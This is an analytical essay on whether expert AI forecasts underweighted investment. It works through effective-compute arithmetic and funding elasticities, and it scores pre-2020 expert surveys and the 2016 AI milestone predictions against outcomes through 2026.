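# Did experts underestimate the role of investment in AI progress?

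## How money, hardware and ideas enter an AI forecast

An AI forecast is an estimate of when machines will be able to do some particular thing, from writing a working program to replacing people in every job. Most surveys of AI researchers before 2020 put human-level AI around the middle of the century or later, and many abilities that researchers expected along the way then arrived far ahead of schedule. Mathematics supplies a stark case. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem, of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, fell around 2054. In September 2026 AI systems solved one of those problems with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

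Spending on AI rose enormously in the meantime. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computation in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This growth in spending and the early arrival of AI milestones suggest that forecasters assumed progress depended on new ideas and overlooked the possibility that more investment would speed it up. Testing this requires calculating how spending translates into capability.

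### The inputs

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output fits a large body of examples. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, which researchers usually give in FLOP (floating-point operations). In 2018 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. It chose to track compute because the other two are hard to measure.

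Compute depends first on money. A company's willingness to spend is the most it will pay for AI computation, usually for one training run. A single run can be a small part of a company's total spending on compute. A comment under *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of an economic model of AI progress, compares an estimated $400 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Companies also need chips for experiments, smaller models and serving customers, so "spending on AI" can mean very different sums in two forecasts that look alike.

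A forecast also depends on hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it improves by about 1.3 times a year. A developer can also get more computation from the same chips by training one model on them for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. This growth is limited because there are economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months, a length the trend reaches around 2027. Run length is a separate input only when "spending" means the price of buying the chips. If a developer rents them by the hour, spending already includes the cost of a longer run.

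Algorithmic progress is a reduction, through better methods, in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates it with a graph of capability against training compute. The line rises, and a better method shifts it to the left, so the same capability takes less computation. Most published estimates put the yearly gain at several-fold, with very wide error bars.

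Most of these calculations don't count data separately. Better data reduces the computation a model needs, so its effect is included in the measured rate of algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's article suggests that it may account for most of that rate. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on good data.

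### Effective compute

Researchers combine these inputs by multiplying them:

*training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar*

*effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress*

Effective compute answers a hypothetical question: how much computation would a developer have needed to get this result with the old methods?

If spending doubles in a year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as before, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, then training compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 and effective compute by a factor of 2.8 × 3 = 8.4. Because the factors multiply, credit is usually divided in proportion to their logarithms. Epoch AI does this when it splits the growth of training compute among faster chips, more chips and longer runs. In this example, algorithms account for about half of the growth in effective compute, spending for about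 a third and cheaper hardware for about a sixth.

Small yearly differences compound quickly. Five such years multiply effective compute by about 42,000. With spending held flat, the yearly factor drops from 8.4 to 4.2 and the five-year total to about 1,300, which is 32 times smaller. To turn growth into a date, a forecaster needs a target:

*years to wait = log(compute required ÷ compute today) ÷ log(yearly growth)*

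If the target needs a million times today's effective compute, reaching it takes 6.5 years at the faster pace and 9.6 years with flat spending. The date depends on the logarithm of compute, so the error in the date is much smaller than the error in compute.

The product is a simplification, and its weak point is the algorithmic factor. Multiplying by a single number assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, but the saving can vary. Epoch AI's article describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer with more money to spend on compute would therefore have measured a bigger algorithmic gain from the same invention.

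The size of the factor also depends on how progress is measured. Many estimates use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. For a similar reason, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) treats effective compute as a useful baseline that misses some nuance, which seems about right.

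### Ideas-limited and spending-limited forecasts

Forecasters disagree about which input most limits AI progress. Some think progress depends on new insights, which more money would hardly speed up. Others think it depends mainly on how much companies and governments spend on computation, data and staff.

If funding rose a hundredfold within a few years, roughly as Josh You's figures show for Anthropic, a forecaster who thinks AI progress is limited by ideas would barely change the predicted date. The money would buy a hundred times the computation, but on this view known methods cannot reach the goal at any scale, and more money does little to speed up the missing insight. OpenAI allowed for something similar in its 2018 analysis, acknowledging that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

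Under the arithmetic above, a spending-limited forecaster brings the date forward by the time the other inputs would have taken to deliver the same hundredfold gain. If only hardware were improving, at 1.3 times a year, a hundredfold rise in spending would bring the date forward by more than seventeen years. If hardware and algorithms together delivered 4.2 times a year, as in the invented example, the same rise would bring it forward by a little over three. So a forecaster who expected slow algorithmic progress had even more reason to consider spending carefully.

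*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is a clear example of a forecast in which spending limits progress. It forecasts the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% success. In its model, the growth of the time horizon is tied to the growth of compute, and investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute spending slows both.

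Most researchers would probably place themselves somewhere between the two positions, and economists have a measure for where. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a one percent change in an input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another writer on AI progress:

*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

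The reasoning is that software progress needs both researchers to come up with ideas and computers to test them. The elasticity of progress with respect to compute is 0.45 here, so a hundredfold increase in research compute, with no more labour, speeds up software progress about eight times. At an elasticity of zero, extra compute would have no effect, which is the pure ideas-limited view. At an elasticity of one, the same increase would speed up progress a hundredfold.

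### What "underweighting investment" can mean

The charge that experts underweighted investment covers three separate mistakes, and a forecaster can make any one of them without the others.

A forecaster may leave out spending altogether by asking only how long the remaining scientific problems will take. In the invented example, that forecaster would use a yearly factor of 4.2 when the true factor is 8.4.

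A forecaster may account for spending but misjudge how strongly progress responds to it. Someone could have predicted the current investment boom exactly and still forecast a late date for AI milestones because they believed that making existing systems larger would stop producing gains. A more accurate budget forecast would not correct this mistake.

A forecaster may also understand the response to spending but fail to foresee how much companies would spend. If spending doubles every year for five years, it grows 32-fold, so someone who expected it to stop at fourfold will underestimate it by a factor of eight, even if the rest of the forecast is right. Forecasters usually expect spending to stop growing because they assume it has a ceiling. *Takeoff speeds update*, for instance, slows the growth of compute in its scenarios on the grounds that spending near $1 trillion is unlikely unless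 AI already seems very close to matching people in all areas.

Forecasters' stated reasons can show whether they left out investment, and comparing their spending forecasts with actual spending shows whether those forecasts were accurate. It is harder to tell whether they misjudged how much progress the spending would produce, because that requires an independent estimate of what the money achieved.

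Expert forecasts may have gone wrong in three main ways. Experts may have ignored spending and thought only about when the necessary insights would come. They may have counted spending but expected it to stop growing much sooner than it did. Or they may have misjudged how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* offers this last explanation for why the best-known forecasting model of 2020 gave dates that now look too late. The explanations overlap if spending also improves algorithms, because part of the algorithmic error would then be an error about investment.

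### Surveys, models and tournaments

The forecasts themselves come in several forms, and they differ in how much they reveal about the forecaster's view of money.

Surveys reveal the least about how much investment forecasters assume. The main series comes from the research group AI Impacts, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The latest survey, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023), had 2,778 respondents and kept almost all of the earlier questions, so answers can be compared across the years. One central question asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how the replies are processed. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability,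 for example a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2110. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves into one. Both steps involve judgement calls. More important here, respondents give dates without stating the spending they assume. A researcher who answered 2060 may have assumed flat budgets, or may have expected a large increase in spending and thought it would not help.

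Models built from inputs put the spending assumption on the page. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020, the subject of the Astral Codex Ten article, estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then how soon developers could afford it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, from 2023, works in a similar way and shows how a modeller writes a ceiling into a forecast. It starts with the cost of the largest training run, extends the trend, and then bends the curve with a formula:

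*investment = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))*

Here *S* is the investment the trend alone would give, and *L* is the most the world would ever spend on one run. While *S* is far below *L*, the formula gives almost the same result as the trend. When the two are equal, investment reaches 63% of the limit, and it never passes the limit however large *S* becomes. Nobody can observe *L* in advance. Epoch AI set it as a share of world output, which gives a hundredfold range of roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. The model's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084.

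Modellers still work this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate the effective compute required for an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They base this estimate on the length of coding tasks that AI can finish, how much AI speeds up engineers, and revenue, rather than on the brain as Cotra did.

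Forecasters in tournaments and standing panels make predictions precise enough to score within a few years. The best known are superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects similarly precise forecasts every month from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

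Todd, who took part in that panel, finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. On one of the questions about money, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. That forecast was off by months, while the survey median on the mathematics problem was off by 28 years, though the revenue question also covered a much shorter period.

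## What the surveys before 2020 predicted and what happened

Researchers have polled AI experts about human-level AI since the early 1970s. In the larger polls taken before 2020, the dates by which experts gave it a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2040 to 2061. Respondents did not state the budgets they assumed, so the best clues to whether they considered spending are how the dates moved as spending grew and which predictions failed.

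### Four surveys and their dates

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence, and published the answers in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 AI would pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The sample was tiny, and the respondents were already committed to that goal of general intelligence.

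The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed a wider group in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote to attendees of conferences on general AI and on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence loosely, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Attendees of the general AI conferences replied at more than twice the rate of the most cited authors, whose median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

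*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first AI Impacts survey. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers responded, 21% of the authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). Respondents who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

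For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in autumn 2019. They received usable forecasts from 296 of the 2,652 people they contacted. They loosened the definition again, requiring machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2060.

| Survey | Respondents | What had to happen | Even odds by |
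|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | AI passes a Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Machines do over 90% of economic tasks better than the median worker | 2060 |

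When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 result with their own method, it came to 2058. The 2019 survey used an easier target, so its date should have been earlier, but it was two years later.

They also repeated the original question to people who had answered it in 2016, and could match 49 pairs of answers. In 2016 this group gave even odds of human-level AI by 2062, and in 2019 they gave even odds by 2076. OpenAI had published its analysis of the rapid growth in training compute in May 2018, more than a year before they answered the second time. The shift is not statistically significant, and with 49 people it could easily be chance. But if these researchers had thought that bigger training runs were bringing human-level AI closer, it would be natural for their date to move earlier, and it did not.

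### The case that experts were waiting for ideas

The best evidence that experts thought ideas, more than money, limited progress is that their forecasts hardly changed with funding. Baum and his co-authors asked respondents to suppose that the field had received $100 billion (a typo made this $1 billion for some), and the predicted dates moved by only a few years. Large investments then began to arrive, but the predicted dates for HLMI did not change between the 2016 and 2019 surveys.

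Müller and Bostrom's survey provides more direct evidence. Before asking for dates, it asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could choose several from a list that did not include more funding. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%, followed by two other approaches that depend on understanding minds or brains, at 42% each. Faster hardware got 37%, large datasets 36%, and methods nobody has yet thought of 33%.

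Their paper also includes a similar, earlier poll. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The organisers also asked when scientists would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, and over half chose one of the same two answers. This second question is relevant to when machines will match human intelligence only if scientists have to understand the brain first.

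Still, this doesn't show that experts thought money was irrelevant. More than a third of respondents picked hardware, about ten percentage points fewer than picked cognitive science. Müller and Bostrom describe their list as an eclectic mix whose particular options matter little, and they found no relation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave. In the 2016 survey, respondents also thought that halving research funding would have prevented a good part of the past decade's progress.

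The wording of the 2016 milestone questions supports the same interpretation. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording, which counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs" could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents therefore had a rich laboratory in mind, but the questions didn't specify how rich the best laboratories would be in 2026. Respondents had to estimate that themselves or, more likely, didn't think about it. The surveys are consistent with forecasters who believed that resources helped and assumed they would grow at roughly the usual rate.

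### Hanson's extrapolation

One forecasting method from this period shows how a predicted date can assume a normal rate of growth. In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson reasoned that researchers judge the past of their own subfield better than the future of AI in general. So he asked people with twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. His own answer for probability-based AI, where he had worked, was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and colleagues he asked at a 2012 conference roughly agreed.

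At a constant rate, a field that covers 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years needs another 180 years to cover the rest, and a field that covers 5% needs another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away "at current rates of progress".

Those last words contain the assumption about inputs. Suppose progress is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, as in the previous section, and that for twenty years only hardware improved, at 1.4 times a year. Compute then grew by a factor of about 840, which covered 10% of the distance. The remaining 90% needs nine more multiplications by 840, which would take 180 years at the same pace. If spending instead triples every year for the next ten years, effective compute grows 4.2 times a year, and those ten years cover what would have taken about 43 years at the old pace. The wait drops from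 180 years to 147.

A ten-year boom therefore takes 33 years off the forecast, which is a large error, but still leaves the date more than a century away. Bringing human-level AI within 42 years would require spending to triple every year, a 10^20-fold increase in total. If Hanson's percentages were right and logarithmic, no realistic amount of money would have corrected the forecast.

In a post based on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, Mark Xu explains the difficulty with a savings account. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. Measured by time, the saver is a tenth of the way there after 24 years, when the account holds $10, but measured by money, that point comes after 217 years, when the account holds $1 billion and the goal is 24 years away. A researcher who says that a field has come 10% of the way could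 mean either. If they are judging by visible results, and results grow exponentially, 10% is close to the end. Hanson's division, applied to the saver in year 217, would predict another 1,950 years instead of 24.

The subfield answers are still somewhat informative. In 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in twenty years. Hanson's method, which extrapolates at the same rate, puts human level around 2093. In 2014 Aaron Dollar estimated less than 1% for robotic grasping, which implies thousands of years. Both forecasts look far too late, at least the one for language, but they correctly put language well ahead of grasping.

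The division uses the average pace over twenty years, so acceleration also matters. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) found only one respondent who had noticed any. Three of the people Hanson added in 2015 and 2016 had noticed recent acceleration. One of them, Henry Kautz, put progress in language at 10%, with a clear acceleration over the previous five years. All three were describing the early years of deep learning, when both spending and methods were changing.

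In a conversation that AI Impacts summarised, Hanson said that the AI boom at the time did not seem different from earlier ones. He expected funding to recede as it had before, which is a reason to use the long-run average deliberately, so he is a poor example of a forecaster who overlooked investment.

Grace's team later applied a version of Hanson's method to a much larger sample. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in the 2025 journal version of their study of the team's 2022 and 2023 surveys. Ignoring any acceleration, the median extrapolation was 19 years to human-level performance in a respondent's own area, down from more than a century about a decade earlier. Part of the drop comes from who answered, since Hanson wanted people with twenty years of experience and the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five. But respondents who started around 2018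 were also extrapolating only from the boom years.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Besides HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrower tasks, with 24 to 52 respondents per task. Their full table gives the estimated number of years until each task had a 50% chance of being feasible. Many of the resulting dates have now passed.

Deciding when AI first did something takes judgement. For outcomes up to mid-2023, the table below follows Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded all 32 tasks. His grading was fairly strict. For example, Zhang's team counted DeepMind's Agent57 as beating professional testers at all Atari games in 2020, but Alexander did not. The forecast year is 2016 plus the number in the paper's table, and the truck-driving date comes from a separate set of questions about jobs.

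| Task | Even odds in 2016 survey | What happened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 1 year early |
| Transcribe accented, noisy speech like a person | 2024 | 2022 | 2 years early |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years early |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2024 | Not by mid-2023, probably soon after | About on time |
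| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Make video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | 2021 | 7 years early |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years early |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Largely by 2026 | About 33 years early |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 4 years late |
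| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 1 year late |
| Beat the best StarCraft players from video | 2022 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 1 year late |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Date not yet reached | Open |

The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and most entrants score very few points. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, a score very few people have matched in any year. The theorem task is harder to grade. It required AI to routinely and autonomously prove publishable theorems and to choose which theorems to prove. AI systems have now proved results far beyond what a top journal requires, but people had posed the famous ones long before, so a strict judge might not accept that AI has met the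 requirement to choose the theorems.

Folding laundry and driving trucks are the physical tasks on the list with the most practical interest. The robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding clothes in late 2024, but this was almost three years after the forecast date, and the survey's standard was the speed and quality of a median employee in a clothing shop. Aurora, a self-driving company, began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. A machine would have to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, and one motorway route is much less than that, so the 2027 forecast for trucks could still prove right or wrong.

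The largest miss came from a later survey, conducted in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". The combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050, but it took less than three. In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to the Live Science report.

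The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, it is arguable whether the result came "without more input from humans". The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026), because he has described guiding the approach until near the end. AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, followed three days later from both Anthropic and OpenAI, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Even if human help disqualifies one of these results, others remain,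 and the forecast was wrong by more than twenty years.

Shortly before AI solved a Millennium problem, experts still disagreed widely about how likely that was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the 2025 expert panel's median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

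### Whether the errors fall where scale mattered

If experts went wrong by neglecting scale, their errors should be largest in the areas that gained most from bigger models and more data, most obviously language and mathematics. Their errors should be smaller in robotics, because robots cannot learn from internet text and data on physical movement is scarce.

The direction of the errors is consistent with this. Nearly every language and coding task in the table came earlier than forecast, as did both mathematical tasks, while folding laundry came later. When Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, he also found that AI had moved faster than experts expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

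The essay task took about seven years, roughly 70% of the 9.6 years forecast, and open-ended question answering took about two-thirds of its forecast time. In the previous section's invented example, a forecaster who leaves out spending overestimates every wait by the same proportion, and the true wait is 67% of the forecast one. The errors in the language forecasts are therefore about as large as leaving out spending would produce. The example's figures are invented and the match is partly luck, but it does show that a larger mistake isn't needed to explain the errors.

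The mathematics forecasts were wrong by more than neglected spending can explain. The Putnam task was achieved in about 28% of the forecast time and the theorem task in about 24%. For neglected spending alone to produce a ratio of one quarter, effective compute would have had to grow about 300-fold a year, which nobody believes. The respondents must also have misjudged how far away the goal was. Perhaps they assumed that mathematics needed a kind of reasoning that neural networks lacked, but language models with reinforcement learning and a great deal of computation could do it. That would be a mistake about which methods would work, or about how strongly capability responds to scale.

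There are other reasons to be careful with this test. The Transformer and the methods built on it also worked first on text, so a forecaster who predicted spending correctly but ignored algorithmic progress would have made errors on the same tasks. The games in the table are weak evidence, since the survey asked about feasibility and hardly anyone spent serious money on Angry Birds after 2019. In a way, this pattern of spending is also evidence about investment, because laboratories put their money into language and mathematics, and those are the tasks AI achieved. The robotics side of the comparison rests on a single overdue task. The contrast with language won't be secure without several more robotics tasks whose predicted dates have passed.

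Researchers had begun to correct the mathematical forecasts well before the results came in. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that the forecast date had moved 29 years closer since 2016 for the Putnam, 12 years for theorems and 25 years for a bestselling novel. They suggest that new language models built on the Transformer may explain the change for novels. By 2022 the median Putnam forecast was 2027, only about two years off. The HLMI forecast, meanwhile, stayed at around 2060, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's milestone forecasts and their HLMI forecast.

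### How much the dates can bear

That disconnection supports the view that most respondents had no model of AI progress at all, with or without investment, which weakens the charge that they underestimated investment in particular. The surveys contain a good deal of evidence for this view.

In 2016 Grace's team asked some people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two are nearly the same event, and if anything full automation should come first. Yet respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years. The gap persisted in 2022 (2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation) and in 2023 (2047 and 2116). The cause is unclear. Respondents asked about full automation first considered four particular jobs, which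 may have made the remaining difficulties more vivid, and only those asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a 50% chance, and the other half gave its probability by a fixed year. AI Impacts found that the first group's median for HLMI was 40 years, while the second group gave it a 30% chance within 40 years. In 2023, the two versions produced estimates of 17 and 34 years.

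The forecast date moved 77 years when the wording changed from "tasks" to "occupations", so it is weak evidence of what respondents thought about funding. But framing effects don't explain every miss. On the Putnam question, one group said 35 years and the other gave even odds by year 50, and both forecasts were far too late.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median milestone date slipped by three years, half of the six-year slip that a constant distance would have produced. In 2022 the median respondent also expected AI to win at poker by 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. This suggests that many respondents were not following AI results closely, and so were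 unlikely to be tracking budgets.

The 2016 respondents did well on the shorter forecasts. Alexander found that they were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and that only one outcome, AI's failure to master Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. His dates differ slightly from those in the table above because he used the medians of the respondents who named years, without averaging in the other group. His method gives a forecast of 2023 for the essay milestone, which was the correct year.

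Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 made the score worse. By his count, ten milestones had happened, and the experts had expected about nine. Using a stricter count, Zhang's team had found the 2016 group slightly too optimistic, with about four milestones due by January 2022 and two achieved.

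These results count strongly against the view that experts could not foresee AI progress. They count less against the claim that experts neglected investment, because growth in inputs compounds. An error of a third on a six-year forecast is two years, which is easy to miss among 32 noisy questions. The same proportional error on a 45-year forecast is 15 years. Good scores up to 2023 would therefore be expected whether or not experts neglected investment, and they are little evidence about the accuracy of the long forecasts.

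The 2022 survey's predictions were much less accurate than the 2016 survey's on the same tasks. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five of the milestones. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Alexander also found almost no correlation, around 0.1 to 0.2, between the order in which experts expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did.

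The forecast date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. After ChatGPT's release, it fell 13 years, to 2047, in the October 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues found this change statistically significant among respondents who were asked to name years (p = 0.0001). The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest.

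This shift can support either side. It shows that researchers respond quickly to evidence, which counts against the idea that they had a fixed belief in slow, insight-driven progress. But training runs had been growing for a decade by then. If respondents had been following that growth, their forecast date should have moved gradually earlier over those years. It barely moved until a product appeared that anyone could try, so they seem to have updated on results rather than inputs.

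The correction was also partial. Grace's team found that 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016 had later dates in the later surveys, and only three had earlier ones. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance moved from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 one. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put the expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence at 2050. Its definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so slow progress in robotics cannot explain the late date.

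## What researchers said about funding, hardware and ideas

AI Impacts asked researchers directly about the effect of money, which their forecast dates don't show. In its 2016 survey, some respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous ten years if one input, such as funding, had been scarcer. Most of them thought that funding and cheap hardware had mattered a good deal, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that experts underestimated investment.

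### Progress with half as much

AI Impacts asked about researchers, hardware, training data, funding and algorithms. Each participant in this part of the survey answered questions on three of these five inputs, chosen at random, so about 111 of the 352 respondents answered on each input. AI Impacts defined "progress" loosely and told participants to think of it as they naturally would.

The funding question began, "Imagine that over the past decade, AI research had half as much funding", with the example of a lab that had $10 million a year instead of $20 million. Respondents then answered "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" with a percentage.

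The hardware question had a different setup but the same closing question. Respondents read that over ten years "the cost of computing hardware has fallen by a factor of 20". They then had to imagine that it "had fallen by only a factor of 5 over that time", with the bracketed note "around half as far on a log scale".

AI Impacts repeated all five questions in summer 2022 for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The table gives the median answers from 2016 and 2022.

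| Input | What respondents imagined | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Half as much effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware | Cost falls 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Training data | Half the effort on bigger, more available datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much | 40% | 35% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% | 50% |

In 2016, the median respondent answered 50% for algorithms, 50% for hardware and 40% for funding. Someone who thought only ideas limited progress would have answered about 50% for algorithms, because that question described conceptual insights arriving half as often, and close to zero for funding. Between 59 and 71 people answered each question.

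If anything, respondents overestimated how much the inputs matter. The questions on hardware and algorithms both halve an input's contribution on something like a log scale. If progress follows the logarithm of effective compute, halving both contributions at once should reduce progress by at most half, yet the two median reductions add up to 100%. Respondents may have thought that neither input is much use without the other, but more likely they answered each question as though that input were the only one that mattered.

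### What a 40% loss would imply

A funding answer can be turned into an elasticity by assuming that progress is proportional to some power of funding:

*progress ∝ funding^a*

If half the funding gives 60% of the progress, then 0.5^a = 0.6 and *a* is about 0.74. A hundredfold rise in funding would then give 100^0.74, or about thirty times as much progress. Respondents in 2016 expected to wait 45 years for HLMI. By their own funding answer, an immediate hundredfold rise would have cut that wait to about eighteen months.

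Hardly any of them can have believed that, and the arithmetic depends heavily on the choice of curve. If each doubling of funding instead adds the same amount of progress, then halving the budget removes one doubling. If that reduces the decade's progress by 40%, the whole decade's progress equals two and a half doublings. A hundredfold rise in funding adds another 6.6, so progress would be about 3.7 times as great and the 45-year wait would fall to about twelve years. The 40% answer fits both curves because the effect of halving the budget is very little evidence of what would happen at a hundred times the budget.

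The hardware answer has the same problem. If progress is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which hardware costs have fallen, a 5-fold fall gives log 5 ÷ log 20, or 54%, of the progress that a 20-fold fall gives. The loss is 46%, close to the median answer of 50%. But a power law with an elasticity of 0.5 also fits, since it predicts exactly half the progress when hardware is four times as expensive.

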